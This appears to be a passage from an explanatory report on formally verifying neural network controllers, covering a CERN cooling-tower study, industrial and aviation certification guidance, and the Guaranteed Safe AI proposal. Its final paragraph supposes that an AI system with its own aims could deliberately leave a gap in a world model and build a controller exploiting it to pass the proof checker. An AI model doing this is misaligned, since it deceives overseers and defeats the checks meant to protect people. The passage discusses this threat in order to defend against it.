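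They also tested all six properties on every possible input. Three temperatures, rounded to one decimal place and limited to realistic ranges, give only 273,921 combinations. The test took 288 seconds, far less than PLCverif needed for most single properties. For inputs rounded this way, it is as conclusive as a proof. But it doesn't scale, because a fourth sensor with 100 possible values would extend it to eight hours.

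nnenum, the fastest program, worked on the least faithful copy of the controller. To use it, Lopez-Miguel and colleagues had to convert the weights by hand, leave out the final layer that turns scores into probabilities, and split the network in two. PLCverif analysed the code that would run on the PLC. The researchers recommend using PLCverif as far as possible, switching to a network verifier when PLCverif becomes too slow, and confirming the results in a simulator. A simulator can expose a false counterexample, but it can't confirm a proof of safety, because if a conversion error made an unsafe network look safe, there would be no counterexample to replay. The aviation rules for checking tools are meant to address this kind of error.

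The study examined single decisions by the network and compared two successive ones, but left the closed loop of network and tower for later work. CERN had not yet put the network into operation when it presented the results.

*Towards Safe and Robust Neural Network Controllers at CERN*, a later CERN review by Fink, Adiego and colleagues, describes how industrial standards treat neural networks. IEC 61511, the safety standard for the process industry, does not consider neural networks for safety instrumented systems, which bring a plant to a safe state when something goes wrong. Engineers therefore can't use the standard to justify giving a network this protective role, which is different from saving energy in a cooling tower. Newer documents, including ISO/PAS 8800 for road vehicles, address machine learning and recommend formal methods for high-risk systems.

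Under these newer documents, Fink and colleagues write, a specification is produced in three steps. A safety engineer states a requirement based on a risk analysis, a control engineer turns it into concrete limits, and a formal methods expert encodes those limits for a tool. Fink and colleagues report that these specialists often misunderstand one another because they use different terms. A verifier can't detect a mistranslation, because it receives only the final formula. CERN's long-term goal is to have tools that safety and control engineers can use directly.

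### Aviation guidance on machine learning in late 2026

EASA classifies AI systems by the degree of human involvement. Level 1 systems assist a person, Level 2 systems act under human oversight, and Level 3 systems act with little or no human intervention in real time. Its guidance for the first two levels dates from March 2024.

In November 2025, EASA published its first proposed regulations on AI, which it presents as a response to the European Union's AI Act. The proposed rules set general standards for systems that assist people or cooperate with them. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that the comment period closed in March 2026 and that EASA had not yet responded to the comments by September. A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

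EASA (2026) first included reinforcement learning in its guidance in a draft released in June, which is open for comment until 12 August. The draft also covers Level 3 systems and symbolic AI. Before it appeared, Ribeiro, Tseremoglou and Santos wrote that aviation rules offered no adequate way to show that a controller trained by reinforcement learning complies with them. A network that steers an unmanned aircraft without human oversight would be a Level 3 system, so the first proposed regulations don't seem to cover it.

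American guidance is also incomplete. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a June 2026 report on research from 2021 to 2024, names collision avoidance as a promising use and describes uncertainty about how to certify such systems with confidence. In August 2025, the standards bodies SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) presented work on a joint document, ARP6983/ED-324. It introduces the "machine learning constituent", a bounded unit that contains one or more trained models and the data processing they need. This unit has its own development process, while conventional methods apply to the system around it.

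For conventional aviation software, the FAA circular recognises DO-333, a supplement to DO-178C that explains how to use formal methods, although developers can't apply it on its own. The role of formal methods in machine learning is less settled. EASA and Collins Aerospace's *IPC Project ForMuLA* concluded that they can assess a trained model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour, and that this helps to meet some key objectives in EASA's 2024 guidance. The project deliberately recommended no particular method or tool. Engineers therefore have official support for the idea of verifying a neural controller, but they still have to persuade the regulator that their verifier and specification are good enough.

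### Guaranteed Safe AI

Some researchers want to use the same division between an untrusted generator and a trusted checker for much more powerful AI. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a family of approaches with three components:

- a world model, which describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings
- a safety specification, which states which effects are acceptable
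- a verifier, which supplies a proof that people can audit, showing that the system meets the specification in the world model

These correspond to the plant model, specification and verifier described in the earlier sections. The guarantee can also be quantitative, such as an upper bound on the probability of harm.

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, launched a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI in 2024 to develop this idea. Under its original plan, people would write a model and a specification for a limited domain, such as an electricity grid, with help from AI. A powerful AI system would then produce a controller for that domain together with a proof, and a trusted program would check the proof before the controller went into use. Nobody would have to know how the AI system found the controller or what it was trying to achieve, because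 the program would reject any controller without a valid proof.

The main objection is that the plan leaves the hardest work to the people who write the world model and the specification. The equations for two aircraft in a vertical plane fit on a page, and even there the first proofs assumed that the intruder flies straight and the sensors have no noise. Nobody has equations of comparable quality for how people respond to a power cut, let alone for an AI system that gives medical advice or runs a company. "Do no harm" is much harder to define than "stay 500 ft apart". Better automatic theorem proving doesn't solve this problem, because even a correct proof doesn't show that the real system is safe if the model is wrong.

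Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model needs only as much detail as the specification and the system's area of use require, and that it can allow for uncertainty instead of predicting exactly what will happen. In the car example, a model that permits any brake delay up to half a second is correct for a car with a delay of 0.3 seconds, though the resulting controller brakes earlier than necessary. People can also inspect a written model and dispute its assumptions, which is much harder when the assumptions are hidden in training data.

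This reply is convincing for power grids and aircraft, where engineers already write such models. It is weaker for a general-purpose assistant, because a model conservative enough to cover everything its users might do would probably rule out nearly every action.

Using AI to write the model also brings back the problem of shared errors. If one system drafts the world model and then designs the controller, the proof checker will not detect a gap in the model. A system with aims of its own could leave such a gap on purpose and design a controller that exploits it. The proof checker protects against a bad controller only if people, or a separate system, have examined the model and the specification first.
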